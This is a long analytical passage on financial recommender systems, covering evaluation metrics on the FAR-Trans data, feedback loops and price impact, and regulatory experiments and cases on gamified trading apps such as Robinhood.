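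Comparing these results with those of the 2022 study gives a better idea of which are robust. That study's data cover a shorter period and more assets, and its returns are for six months.

| Recommender | Six-month return, 2022 study | Compared with the market |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | +14.2% | Better |
| Market average | +10.3% | – |
| Random forest | +5.8% | Worse |
| User-based neighbours | −3.4% | Worse |
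| LightGCN | −6.4% | Worse |

LightGCN trailed the market in both studies, while the random forest trailed it in the earlier study and ranked first in FAR-Trans. The neighbour method lost money in the earlier data and had an nDCG of only 0.14, although it looks like a good compromise in FAR-Trans. The evidence that lists predicting purchases earn poor returns is therefore stronger than the evidence that any one alternative succeeds. But the two datasets overlap in time, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

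Six months may also be too short a test. When Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues sorted clients into three-month groups by average holding time, the most common group was 15 to 18 months. A purchase that looks bad after six months may look sensible after eighteen. In the 2025 analysis, the correlation stayed between about −0.13 and −0.05 for horizons from one month to a year, the longest tested.

### Counting only profitable purchases

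An obvious remedy is to reward a recommendation only if the client buys the asset and it makes money. *Parallel and Multi-Stage Knowledge Graph Retrieval for Behaviorally Aligned Financial Asset Recommendations* (2025) uses a measure of this kind, which checks the top three recommendations against the assets that the client bought within 180 days and that gained value over that period. In a strongly rising market, almost any purchase would qualify, including one that did much worse than an index fund.

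A more serious weakness appears in the 2022 study's results for a version of nDCG that counts each profitable purchase in proportion to its return and each loss-making purchase as zero. The popularity list scored highest, at 0.121, although its assets lost 6.3 per cent on average over six months. A price-based model whose assets gained 12.1 per cent scored only 0.004.

The popularity list scored well because it contained many more of the assets that clients bought, and some of those happened to rise. Losses on the others did not lower its score. A system trained on this reward would still have an incentive to recommend popular assets. Subtracting losses would remove part of that incentive, but the system would still receive no reward for recommending a good fund that clients had never heard of.

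### Following the most successful clients

Another approach is to learn only from the clients who did best. *Impact of Expert-Following Strategies in Financial Asset Recommendation*, a study published in July 2026, tests a simple version on FAR-Trans. It ranks clients by past return, keeps the top 5 per cent and scores each asset i as follows:

score(i) = Σ max(return of client u, 0) × (number of times u bought i)

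The sum runs over the chosen clients, so the assets bought most often by the biggest winners rank first. The method then recommends the ten highest-scoring assets to everyone.

| List | Six-month return | Sharpe ratio | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of clients | 24.6% | 1.19 | 0.176 |
| Top 10% of clients | 13.3% | 0.63 | 0.181 |
| Popularity | 10.0% | 0.35 | 0.201 |
| Random forest | 21.8% | 1.90 | 0.008 |
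| Market average | 8.0% | 3.33 | 0.007 |

By these figures, following the top 5 per cent earns more than the random forest and predicts purchases almost as well as popularity. The study's explanation is that the best clients are skilled, and it cites Coval and colleagues (2021), who found that successful individual investors tend to remain successful. But it does not test whether that holds for this bank's clients.

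Luck alone would produce many impressive records. If each of the 29,090 clients had an even chance of beating the market in any half-year, about 455 of them would beat it six times in a row. Clients' results are also closely related, because so many hold the same few assets. When one of those assets rises sharply, a large group of clients can enter the top 5 per cent together.

The formula for past returns makes skill even harder to identify. As printed, it values the shares a client holds now at both the old and the new prices. A client who bought a share yesterday, after its price had tripled over the year, would get credit for the whole rise. If the formula was used as printed, the "experts" include people who just bought shares that had recently risen, and following them partly means following past prices.

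The list from the top 5 per cent also took much more risk than the market average, as its lower Sharpe ratio indicates. Its tests begin in the second half of 2020, after the crash, so they mostly cover a period when riskier investments did well. Expanding the group to the top 10 per cent almost halves the return, which suggests that a small number of clients or assets produced much of the gain.

The study reports that its gains over the market are statistically significant, based on ten test runs. But each run starts two weeks after the previous one and shares 19 of its 20 evaluation dates with it. *One Basket, Many Experts* (Unno, Maeda and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose writers include the first study's team, acknowledges that this overlap makes such tests too optimistic.

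The follow-up also gives some indirect evidence on whether the clients were skilled. When the researchers used 92 of the more easily traded shares and selected the top clients by Sharpe ratio instead of raw return, the list's six-month return fell from 24.6 to 16.6 per cent and its Sharpe ratio from 1.83 to 1.32. If skill explained the clients' success, adjusting for risk should have helped to identify the skilled ones. Unno and colleagues think that the adjustment shrinks and distorts the group of experts. Alternatively, raw returns may pick out clients who held volatile shares that then kept rising.

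Their main proposal is to keep the experts' top choices and replace the last few with the assets whose returns are least correlated with the rest. Replacing four of the ten raised the Sharpe ratio from 1.79 to 2.12 and lowered nDCG from 0.391 to 0.362. Filling those four places at random gave an average Sharpe ratio of 2.03, so most of the improvement came from spreading the money more widely.

Unno and colleagues also estimated trading costs, using the bank's transactions as a rough guide to how easily each share trades. For a client with 100,000 euros, replacing two of the ten assets still helped after costs. For a client with 300,000 euros, the changed list did slightly worse than the original because the added shares trade so thinly. They then repeated the comparison before costs, with four replacements, over six separate half-years. The Sharpe ratio improved in four of the six, which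 could easily happen by chance. They estimate that confirming an improvement of that size would take about 25 half-years of data, more than twice the length of the whole dataset.

To test directly for skill, researchers could select the clients with the best returns in one period and follow what they bought in the next. They would compare those purchases with other clients' purchases of equally risky assets that had recently risen by similar amounts. If the selected clients' purchases kept doing better across several separate periods, including a falling market, skill would be a much better explanation than luck.

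### What the bank showed its clients

FAR-Trans records what clients bought but not what the bank had shown them. The recommenders treat every asset a client did not buy as uninteresting to that client, even if the client had never heard of it.

Suppose a bank promotes fund A to 1,000 clients, of whom 50 buy it, and fund B to 100 clients, of whom 8 buy it. A model trained only on purchase counts would rank A far above B, even though 8 per cent of the clients who were shown B bought it, compared with 5 per cent for A. The ranking reflects the bank's promotion policy rather than clients' preferences. If the bank then promotes A more because of this ranking, the next set of records will favour A even more strongly.

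Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues raise a similar concern about human advisers, whose past suggestions may have influenced the purchases in the data. This bias affects the two measures differently. The return on a new list is easy to calculate afterwards from prices, whether or not anyone bought the assets, but the number of clients who would have bought them is unknown. The random forest's nDCG of 0.0237 shows that clients rarely bought its choices on their own, but they might have accepted them as recommendations. Unno and colleagues make the same point about the unfamiliar shares they add to their lists. The conflict between purchases and profit may therefore be smaller for recommendations that clients see.

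Off-policy evaluation could help to answer this question if the bank had logged what it displayed and with what probability. The standard way to reweight the logged responses is the inverse-propensity estimate:

estimated reward = (1/n) · Σ [ π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ) ] · rᵢ

For visit i, xᵢ is the client's record, aᵢ is the item the bank displayed and rᵢ is the reward. The old policy μ displayed that item with probability μ(aᵢ | xᵢ), called the propensity, and the new policy π would display it with probability π(aᵢ | xᵢ). The estimate is right on average if the propensities are correct and the old policy had some chance of displaying every item the new policy might display to the same client.

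Suppose the old policy displayed a fund on 2 per cent of visits, and the new policy would always display it. Each visit where the old policy displayed the fund gets a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, and every other visit gets a weight of 0. With 10,000 logged visits, the estimate uses only about 200. If four of those 200 clients bought the fund, the estimated purchase rate is 50 × 4/10,000, or 2 per cent. Two purchases more or fewer would change the estimate to 3 or 1 per cent. Differences of that size are quite likely, because the number of purchases has a standard deviation of about two.

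The problem is worse when the reward is the amount invested. If the four buyers invest 1,000 euros each, the new policy appears to bring in 20 euros per visit. If one of them invests 50,000 euros instead, the estimate rises to 265 euros, so a bank could replace its policy because of one wealthy client.

Analysts can cap the weights to make the estimate vary less from one sample to the next, but the capped estimate would undervalue any fund that the old policy rarely displayed. With a cap of 10, the four purchases would give an estimated purchase rate of 0.4 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

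None of this is possible with FAR-Trans, because it records neither the displays nor their probabilities. A bank that wanted usable records would have to log both and vary what it displays among funds suitable for each client. If it displayed the fund in the example on 10 per cent of visits, the weight would fall from 50 to 10, and the standard error of the estimated purchase rate from about 1 percentage point to 0.4. However, five times as many clients would see a fund that the bank's current policy ranks lower.

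## A fund platform that recommends last year's winners

Unlike FAR-Trans, the 2023 field study by Zhu and colleagues can show how a recommendation changes what clients buy, because the platform they studied used a known rule to choose which funds to display. The platform belongs to a large e-commerce company that also sells mutual funds. When a customer opens a fund's page, the platform also lists the five funds of the same type with the highest returns over the past year.

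Everyone who views that page on the same day sees the same list, and nothing customers do changes the rule. The platform therefore doesn't use reinforcement learning or any other kind of learning. The study measures how investors respond to a list, which is half of a feedback loop. The other half would be a system that learned from those responses.

The data cover a random sample of 12,441 investors in 2015 and 2016. They include each investor's purchases, redemptions, clicks and answers to a compulsory questionnaire about income, education and debt.

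### Just above and just below the cut-off

Funds with high past returns attract buyers even without a list, so comparing all listed funds with all others would exaggerate the list's effect. Zhu and colleagues instead use a regression discontinuity design, in which researchers look for a sudden jump at an arbitrary cut-off. The platform lists the fund ranked fifth but not the one ranked sixth, even if their returns are almost the same. If purchases drop sharply after fifth place while returns, fees and size change gradually, the list is the likely cause of the drop.

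The main comparison is between funds ranked third to fifth and funds ranked sixth to eighth:

log(purchases) = β · listed + f(annual return) + controls

Here "listed" is 1 for the higher three ranks and 0 for the lower three, and f is a curve that absorbs the gradual effect of past returns. The controls include fees, fund size, other past returns and the month. The estimated β is 0.055, which means 5.6 per cent more purchases for listed funds.

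Several checks support a causal interpretation. Fees, size and risk change smoothly around the cut-off, and there is no sign that fund companies manipulate their returns to get past it. Purchases also don't differ significantly between the fourth and fifth funds, which are both on the list, or between the sixth and seventh, which are both off it.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The listed funds had an average annual return of 57 per cent and the unlisted ones 46 per cent, so the result depends on how well f captures that difference. When Zhu and colleagues compare only the fifth and sixth funds, the estimate falls to 2.9 per cent.

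The effect may be larger than 5.6 per cent. That estimate uses the logarithm of purchases, which is undefined when a fund sells nothing. Most funds in the sample probably sold nothing on most days, since the study's sales analysis covers 21,834 combinations of fund and day, while its analysis of customers' research covers 5,339 purchases. The usual solution is to add 1 to every count. If the researchers did this, 5.6 per cent is the rise in "purchases plus one", which understates the rise in purchases. Their check with a Poisson model, which handles zeros directly, gives a coefficient of 0.401, or 49 per cent more purchases.

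A newspaper list produced an effect of similar size. Every quarter since 1994, the Wall Street Journal has listed the ten funds in each category with the best returns over the previous 12 months. Kaniel and Parham, in *WSJ Category Kings*, found that funds that just made the list received 31 per cent more new money in a quarter than those that just missed it. In *Media attention and investment decisions*, they add that the effect occurred only when the newspaper displayed the list prominently, although the list contained no new information in either case.

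### What happened to the buyers

Zhu and colleagues also followed each investment from the first purchase until the customer had sold all of it. Buyers of listed funds earned 0.9 basis points less than buyers of unlisted ones. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the difference on 2,000 euros would be 18 cents.

That unit may be wrong. With 4,618 investments, the reported standard error of 0.45 implies that individual returns varied by about 15 units at most. Fifteen basis points is 0.15 per cent, far too little for a sample that includes share funds in those two years. If the figures are really percentage points, the loss on 2,000 euros would be 18 euros. With either unit, the difference is about two standard errors, just enough to pass the usual significance test.

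Unlike the effect on purchases, this difference is only an association. The list may change who buys a fund as well as how many people buy it. Customers who follow a list may be hurried or inexperienced and might have done just as badly with another fund, so we can't use the comparison to work out what the same people would have earned without the list.

Click data show that in the three days before a purchase, buyers of listed funds looked at about as many funds as other buyers but spent 65 seconds less on each. The difference was clearest for alternatives of the same type. These times are gaps between clicks, so they include any time when the customer had put the phone down.

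Zhu and colleagues studied the timing of customers' sales by calculating what each customer would have earned by waiting another three months. Buyers of unlisted funds would have lost a further 3.3 per cent, and buyers of listed funds 1.6 per cent. Selling was therefore the right decision for both groups on average, but it saved the buyers of listed funds less. Zhu and colleagues describe this as worse timing, though it was worse only in comparison with that of the buyers of unlisted funds.

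The study also reports that listed funds' annual returns fell by 23 percentage points over the next three months, compared with 14 points for unlisted funds, and treats this as evidence of worse results for buyers. But these returns cover the previous twelve months, and most of that period came before a new buyer invested. Suppose a fund gained 20 per cent in one quarter and 5 per cent in each of the next three, for an annual return of 39 per cent. If it gains another 5 per cent in the following quarter, the first quarter drops out of the calculation and the annual return falls to 22 per cent, although the new buyer has made money. Funds at the top of a ranking are especially likely to have had one unusually strong quarter.

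### Who loses most from the list

Zhu and colleagues scored investors on income, education and debt, then divided them into three groups by socioeconomic status. The lowest group contains 78 per cent of the sample, so its members are closer to the platform's typical customers than to a disadvantaged minority.

| Status | Investors | Rise in purchases | Difference in return (standard error) | Change in research time per fund | Difference in gain from waiting |
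|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,657 | 4.1% | −1.13 (0.46) | −82 seconds | +2.6 points |
| Medium | 1,855 | 2.0% | −1.11 (0.79) | +14 seconds | −0.5 points |
| High | 929 | 1.6% | +1.60 (1.98) | +11 seconds | −0.3 points |

The study concludes that low-status investors follow the list most and are the only ones it harms. The table does not fully support this conclusion. The return difference is almost identical for the low and medium groups, and it is statistically significant only for the low group because that group is much larger. The estimate for the high group is too imprecise to conclude much from.

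If the researchers added 1 to every purchase count, their estimates also depend partly on how much each group buys. Low-status investors made 3,221 of the investments in the return analysis and high-status investors made 511. If both groups had responded equally in proportion to their purchases, the low-status estimate would be about six times as large as the high-status one. It is only 2.5 times as large, so high-status investors may have responded more strongly, proportionally.

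The better evidence of unequal harm comes from the timing of sales, which differs significantly between listed and unlisted funds only in the low-status group. This should concern a platform even if the other comparisons are inconclusive, because these customers are the least able to absorb a loss.

### A list that learns from sales

The platform ranks funds by their returns, so extra purchases of a listed fund don't directly help it stay on the list. They would if the platform learned from sales.

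Suppose two funds, A and B, track the same index at the same cost, and 100 customers a day buy one or the other. The system lists whichever fund has sold more so far. The listed fund gets 53 of the customers on average, 13 per cent more than the other fund. This advantage is between the study's estimates of 5.6 and 49 per cent.

On the first day there is no list, and by chance A sells 52 and B sells 48. The system lists A, which then outsells B by about six a day. Either fund may still take the lead in the first few days, since daily sales vary by about five either way. But once one fund is 40 sales ahead, which takes about a week, the chance that it ever falls behind is less than 1 per cent.

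After 100 days the leader, say A, has about 5,300 of the 10,000 sales. If customers had no preference and no list influenced them, each fund would have about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. The records therefore show an apparent preference of

(5,300 − 5,000) / 50 = 6 standard deviations

Customers don't prefer A, but an analyst could feel very confident that they do, because pure chance would produce a gap this large only about twice in a billion trials. Collecting more data in the same way would make the false result look stronger. If the list's effect were only 5.6 per cent, it would take about 485 days of records for the gap to reach six standard deviations.

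Simulations with more users and products show a similar process. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and introduced ten new products at every step. Users knew most of each product's value to them in advance, but the order in which products were listed also affected their choices. The paper compared standard recommenders, such as popularity lists and collaborative filtering, with an ideal one that had access to each user's tastes.

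When they trained each recommender only once, users' choices became slightly more alike for a while, then returned to the level the ideal recommender would have produced. When they retrained at every step, choices kept growing more alike, beyond that level, with no corresponding benefit to users. People whose choices most resembled someone else's also tended to get less value from what they chose.

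The simulated users probably respond to position far more strongly than real investors do. A simulated user chooses the first product over the fifth unless they value the fifth at least 3.6 times as highly. The simulation therefore supports the direction of the effect, but a fund platform can't use it to estimate how quickly its customers' portfolios would converge.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let the users' interests change too. A simulated user's interest in a product rises with each click and falls each time the user ignores it. With 100 products and five on display, every recommender they tried, including two bandits, soon concentrated on about five products, except one that chose purely at random.

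### A list that moves prices

Recommendations can also change the returns a system learns from. To estimate by how much, van der Beck, Bouchaud and Villamaina (2024), in *Ponzi Funds*, use a standard formula for the effect of purchases on a share's price:

price rise = θ · σ · √(Q/V)

Q is the value of the extra purchases, V is the share's normal daily trading, and σ is its daily volatility. In this formula, θ is a constant unrelated to risk aversion, and many studies estimate it to be near 1.

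Suppose an app with a million users recommends a small company with $5 million of daily share trading and a daily volatility of 4 per cent. If 625 users each invest $2,000, their purchases equal a quarter of a normal day's trading and raise the price by about 2 per cent. The same purchases in a large company with $5 billion of daily trading and a daily volatility of 1.5 per cent would raise the price by only about 0.02 per cent.

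A system rewarded for each day's return would log the 2 per cent as a success and recommend the small company again. After five such days, the price would have risen from 100 to about 110. Van der Beck and colleagues find that about half of such a price rise disappears within five to ten days in their data on exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are funds whose units trade like shares. If the same happened here after the recommendations stopped, the price would settle near 105. Customers who bought on the last day would have lost almost 5 per cent, although the system had recorded all five recommendations as successes.

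A reward measured over a month would include the reversal and discourage some of these recommendations. But half of the rise would remain and count as a gain, so the system would still overestimate its ability to pick shares.

Robinhood's Top Movers list shows that a list can direct purchases towards particular shares. At the time of Barber, Huang and colleagues' study, *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (2021), the list displayed the 20 shares whose prices had moved most, up or down, since the previous day's close. This rule is also fixed, but purchases can affect which shares it selects. If users' purchases push up the price of a share that has already risen, the price moves further from the previous close and the share is more likely to stay on the list.

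Robinhood required a company to be worth at least $300 million to appear on the list, which allowed another regression discontinuity design. Among shares with large enough price moves, Robinhood's users were more likely to buy those of companies worth $300 million to $350 million than those of companies worth $250 million to $300 million, which the list excluded. Consistent with the list's mix of gainers and losers, they bought heavily among the biggest of both, whereas other small investors preferred gainers.

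Barber and colleagues then looked at herding, which means that many investors buy the same thing at the same time. They used counts of how many Robinhood users held each share between May 2018 and August 2020, and picked out the shares with the largest percentage increases each day, about ten a day. Over the next 20 trading days these shares lost 4.7 per cent on average, after adjusting for the market. The losses grew with the size of the surge:

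| Increase in users in one day | Episodes | Average loss over the next month |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | More than 20,000 | 1.8% |
| At least 750% | 45 | 19.6% |

These losses followed surges of every origin, including some that probably began on internet forums, so they don't measure the effect of appearing on the list. They also don't prove that the purchases moved the prices, though that is likely. The losses occurred only among companies worth less than $1 billion, where purchases have the most effect, and they were larger after March 2020, when small investors traded more. Robinhood users as a whole did not do reliably worse than standard benchmarks, so the losses fell mainly on those who joined a surge.

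### Why funds are different

When more people want to buy a company's shares, the price rises until enough holders agree to sell. An open-ended fund instead creates new units at the current value of its holdings, so a thousand new customers don't raise the unit price directly. This is why the lists of shares and of funds carry different risks.

New money can still raise the fund's price indirectly, because the fund has to invest it. Van der Beck and colleagues studied American ETFs from 2019 to 2024 and describe one specialised fund whose holdings were worth 20 times the daily trading in those shares. If the fund took in 1 per cent more money, it had to buy shares equal to a fifth of a day's trading, which pushed up the value of the shares it already owned. The fund's price quadrupled in 2021 and then collapsed.

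On average, a 10 per cent return brought in another 2 per cent of new money over the following months, and investors responded about equally whether or not the fund's own purchases had caused the gain. Ranking funds by return would also fail to separate the two kinds of gain, and would bring in still more money. But for most funds that track a broad index, the effect of their purchases on price is close to zero. Even among large, concentrated funds, which are the most vulnerable, this effect explained only 8 per cent of the variation in returns.

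Over a longer period, extra money can make a fund's results worse. *Uneasy lies the head that wears a crown*, a thesis that uses the Wall Street Journal list, finds that an unexpected inflow of 10 per cent reduces a fund's alpha, the return beyond what its level of risk would explain, by 0.95 percentage points in the next quarter. One common explanation is that a larger fund runs out of good investments or has to pay more for them. Funds that just made the list received an extra 2.4 per cent, which by this estimate would reduce their alpha by about 0.2 percentage points in the next quarter.

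Purchases of an ordinary mutual fund therefore tend to make it less likely to appear again on a list of top performers. A system that ranked funds by sales would remove this limit, because a fund could keep its place while its returns declined.

### Many advisers with the same advice

Zhu and colleagues warn that even a list without personalisation could create systemic risk, because many investors would buy similar funds and suffer losses together. Barber and colleagues cite a 2018 study of Chile, in which Da, Larrain, Sialm and Tessada found that many pension savers followed one advisory firm. The firm's recommendations caused them to switch funds together and influenced market returns.

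Several advisers can have the same effect without coordinating. Platforms that rank funds by annual return all use the same public prices, so their lists will overlap heavily. If last year's winners were mostly technology funds, every platform would recommend mostly technology funds.

Systems that learn only from their own customers' purchases could behave differently. In the example with funds A and B, chance decides which fund takes the lead. If ten platforms started independently, the probability of all ten settling on the same fund would be 1 in 512. Customers within each platform would become more alike, while differences would remain between platforms.

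This independence disappears if platforms copy each other's bestseller lists or train on the same purchase data. Prices also connect platforms, because when one platform's customers push up a share's price, every system that learns from returns becomes more likely to recommend it. A regulator that wants to detect herding therefore needs to compare recommendations across platforms, since each platform's own records may look normal.

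### Exploration, random display and holdout groups

Exploration, the standard remedy for the loop through data, achieves little by itself. If the system in the example lists B on ten of the 100 days, A sells 53 on each of the other 90 days and 47 on each of those ten, for a total of 5,240. If the system still ranks funds by total sales, the apparent preference for A falls only from six standard deviations to 4.8.

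The system also has to account for what it displayed. Each fund sells about 53 on the days it is on the list, so comparing only those days shows no preference. Chaney and colleagues recommend logging the recommendations alongside users' behaviour for this reason. In a preliminary test, they found that reweighting the data could make users' choices less alike and more valuable to those users.

Random display is a stronger version. If the platform tosses a coin each day to decide which fund to list, A's average sales will be about 53 on its 50 listed days and 47 on the other 50. The difference of six has a standard error of 1, so the list's own effect is measured as strongly as the false preference of six standard deviations that appeared in the same 100 days before. Total sales of A and B are about equal, as they should be. Tossing the coin separately for each customer would be better still,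 because a busy day or a piece of news would then affect both groups.

The randomness must continue, because a platform that stops will start accumulating misleading records again. Small amounts can also backfire if customers' interests change. Jiang and colleagues found that adding a little randomness to a recommender that knew users' interests exactly made those interests drift faster, because it helped the recommender find products that users could become most absorbed in. Larger amounts slowed the drift. Continual random exploration and a steadily growing supply of new products worked best, but a fund platform can't add suitable funds as fast as a video site adds videos.

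A holdout group is a randomly chosen set of customers who never see the recommendations. It could show whether the list makes investors worse off, which the field study leaves open. The platform would compare the returns of all customers in each group, including those who bought nothing from the list. If returns vary by 15 percentage points between customers and the list lowers everyone's return by 0.9 points, the test needs about 4,400 customers per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the loss. If the list lowers returns by that amount for only one customer in ten, the test needs about 440,000 per group. A large platform has that many customers, but a small one may only be able to measure research time and the timing of sales.

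Holdout groups are much less useful for measuring the feedback loop through prices. Customers who never see a recommendation still trade at prices changed by it, and those who already own the share gain from the rise. To measure the effect on prices, the platform has to randomise the shares instead of the customers. It could list similar small companies, recommend half of them at random, and compare the two halves' prices over the following months.

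The platform could also limit the effect directly. By the formula above, keeping the small company's price rise below 0.5 per cent means keeping extra purchases below about $78,000 a day, or 39 customers with $2,000 each. If showing the share to a million users led to 625 purchases, the platform could show it to only about 62,000 of them, chosen at random from those the share suits.

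## Trading apps and the reward for activity

The fund platform in the previous section chose its list by a fixed rule. A broker that wanted a system to learn which lists, notifications and offers to show would need a reward, and activity is the easiest one to collect. On many apps, each trade also earns the firm money.

### How a broker's income enters the reward

Brokers traditionally earned a commission on each trade, while investment advisers charged a yearly percentage of the client's assets. Wendlandt (2023) explains in *Robinhood Financial LLC vs. Secretary of the Commonwealth & another*, a judgment of the highest court in Massachusetts, that some brokers now charge no commission and instead rely on payments for order flow. Trading firms make these payments to brokers for sending them customers' orders to execute. The broker's revenue still depends on the number of trades, and the broker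 has some incentive to choose the trading firm that pays it most over the one that gives customers the best price.

Brokers can also earn fees from funds that their own company manages, and interest on cash that clients leave uninvested. In an invented example, a client has $10,000. Her broker receives 40 cents for each trade she makes in shares or ETFs, and earns 2 per cent a year on her uninvested cash after paying her interest. It earns 0.6 per cent a year on money she puts in its own mutual fund, but receives no payment per trade.

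| What the client does for a year | Trades | Broker's income |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the money in cash | 0 | $200 |
| Trades shares 15 times a month | 180 | $72 |
| Buys the broker's own fund | 1 | $60 |
| Buys another company's index ETF | 1 | $0.40 |

A system rewarded for revenue would steer her towards cash, and one rewarded for trades would steer her towards frequent trading. Neither would be rewarded for suggesting the other company's index fund, which could well be the best choice for a long-term saver. A designer who uses revenue as the reward builds in every conflict of interest created by the firm's prices, even if nobody intends it.

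Frequent trading usually hurts the client. The standard evidence is Barber and Odean's 2000 study, which found that the individual investors who traded most earned the lowest returns. Those investors paid commissions, so the cost may be smaller on apps that charge none.

### Points and lists in the Canadian experiments

Regulators have measured how strongly an app's design affects trading. The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) ran its first experiment with the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company. According to the OSC's *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022), 2,430 Canadians each received $10,000 in play money to invest in six companies with invented names. Prices followed those of real, very small technology companies, and participants could trade over seven simulated weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a plain app, one that awarded 100 points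 per trade, or one that displayed three "top traded" companies each week.

Participants could exchange 1,200 points for one cent, and each trade earned points worth only about a twelfth of a cent. Even so, people who received points made 39 per cent more trades than people with the plain app.

The list had no effect on the number of trades, but it changed what people traded. The listed companies accounted for 50 per cent of the value traded, compared with 44 per cent on the plain app. This is a relative increase of 14 per cent in their share of the value traded, although the OSC's summary describes it as a 14 per cent higher likelihood of trading those companies.

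Trading was free in this experiment, so fees didn't discourage people from collecting points. Participants could earn up to $1.70 extra for a good final balance, which gave them some reason to trade carefully, but the OSC acknowledges that they may have taken more risk than they would with their own savings. The typical participant finished in about 12 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the appeal of points would fade after a week or collecting them would become a habit.

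The OSC's *Gamification Revisited* describes a second experiment, which tested four other features on 3,509 Canadians. Three of these promoted the same companies each week in different ways. A feed of invented posts from other users raised the promoted companies' proportion of trading volume by 12 per cent, and a display of a successful trader's purchases and sales raised it by 18 per cent. A table of how many users had bought and sold each company had no significant effect.

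Following the promoted trades was profitable for the first two weeks, after which gains and losses alternated. Participants therefore saw the trader succeed before they saw any losses, and fewer people might copy a trader who started badly.

The fourth feature was a leaderboard that ranked participants by weekly return. It reduced the number of trades by 14 per cent, although the researchers had thought it might encourage trading. A learning system has an advantage over a designer who relies on intuition because it can find which features raise trading without a theory of why they do.

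How successful copying other traders appears also depends on the measure used. The 2022 report cites an analysis of 28 million trades on a platform with social features, in which 84 per cent of copied trades made money, compared with 59 per cent of trades that users chose independently. Winning trades gained about 0.18 per cent in both groups, but losing trades lost 0.9 per cent on average when copied and 0.38 per cent when chosen independently. By these figures, the average copied trade gained only 0.005 per cent, while the average independent trade lost about 0.05 per cent. Copying was therefore slightly better, but a system rewarded for the number of winning trades would greatly overrate it.

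### Notifications and prize draws in the British experiment

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) designed a harder test, in which trading cost money. For *Digital engagement practices*, Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (2024) recruited 9,140 people in the UK, about half of whom used trading apps. Each received 10,000 experimental pounds, worth 50p in real money, to divide among nine investments of low, medium and high risk. They then had five minutes to trade or to earn 1p at a time by copying short strings of letters and numbers.

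Every investment grew by 4 per cent a minute on average but otherwise moved unpredictably, and each trade after the initial allocation had a 2 per cent fee. The best strategy was therefore to invest everything at the start, stop trading and spend the five minutes typing. People with the plain app still made 13.6 trades on average, and 36 per cent of their trades were in the riskiest investments.

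| Feature | Change in number of trades | Change in proportion of trades in the riskiest investments |
|---|---|---|
| Prices that flash red or green | Not significant | Not significant |
| Push notifications about price movements | +1.5 (11%) | +3.5 points |
| Leaderboard of successful traders | Not significant | Not significant |
| Points that improve the odds in a £10 prize draw | +1.6 (12%) | +2 points |

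The prize draw was worth only 0.1p to the average participant. A new notification appeared every 15 seconds, always about a medium-risk or high-risk company, which probably explains part of the shift towards risky trades. It is less clear why the prize draw had a similar effect, since it did not single out any investment. None of the features significantly changed how much risk participants held at the end, which suggests that they both bought and sold more of the risky investments.

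Gathergood and colleagues found no significant effect on returns, but their experiment was far too small to detect the likely loss. Each additional trade lowered returns by about 0.1 percentage points, so 1.5 extra trades would lower them by about 0.15 points. The standard deviation of returns across participants was 28.6 points. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the loss would require about 570,000 people in each group, and the experiment had about 1,800.

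Participants shown the features completed between 1.1 and 3.8 fewer strings, depending on the feature, and so lost between 1.1p and 3.8p in typing income. By comparison, the extra trades prompted by notifications cost them less than 0.1p. Even the flashing prices and the leaderboard, which did not significantly increase the number of trades, distracted participants from paid work. A broker that judged its notifications only by customers' returns would miss this lost income.

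Points increased trading much less than they did in the first Canadian experiment. Gathergood and colleagues suggest that the trading fee may explain the difference. They also note that each participant saw only one feature, while real apps combine several, and that an experiment with such small stakes can't measure long-term effects.

### What a learning system would find

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose every feature in advance and kept the groups fixed until the end, so none of them involved a learned policy. The results show which features a policy would learn to use if a broker rewarded it for activity.

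A small change would turn the British experiment into a bandit algorithm. After every few hundred users, the app would give the feature that had produced the most trades to a larger share of the next users. Based on the averages above, it would settle on notifications or the prize draw, which have almost the same average. If the reward were attention instead of trades, it could settle on any of the four features.

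A contextual bandit could target the people who respond most. In the British experiment, flashing prices and the leaderboard increased trading more among people with low financial literacy than among others. Notifications and the prize draw increased trading more among women than among men. Among people under 35, every feature except flashing prices led to a riskier final portfolio, although the features had no such effect in the whole sample.

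The system could do this without a record of anyone's financial literacy. Participants with higher literacy opened the information about risk and past performance more often, so an app could infer literacy from those clicks. A policy rewarded for trades might then learn to show leaderboards mainly to customers who skip the risk information. These subgroup results are less certain than the main ones because the researchers compared many groups, but the difference by literacy remained after they adjusted for age and gender.

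Records of real customers are consistent with this. Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, in *Playing the market*, combined trading records from several UK apps with users' credit files. After allowing for demographic differences, returns were significantly worse and large losses were 4.8 percentage points more common on apps with many such features than on those with few. Users of apps with many such features also traded more often. But people who like to trade may choose more exciting apps, and the researchers warn against reading the result as cause and effect.

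### Robinhood in Massachusetts

The best-known legal case about these features concerns the American broker Robinhood. According to the Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order* (2024), Robinhood's customers had a median age of about 31 and a median account size of about $240, and about half were investing for the first time.

According to the order, Robinhood's app displayed digital confetti after a customer's first trade. New customers rubbed an image that worked like a lottery scratch card to receive a free share. People waiting for a debit card could move up the queue by tapping a picture of the card up to 1,000 times a day. Some customers who had just deposited money received a notification that choosing shares was hard, with a link to the Top Movers list, whose influence on purchases the previous section described. Others received a link to the 100 most popular shares.

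The order also says that more than 200 customers who reported no investment experience averaged at least five trades a day. Twenty-five of them made 125,790 trades in total, about 5,000 each. A system rewarded for the total number of trades would gain about as much from one of those 25 as from 5,000 customers who each traded once. The reward would therefore strongly favour finding more customers like them and keeping them active, even though they are a tiny fraction of users. The order does not establish how much of their trading the app's features caused.

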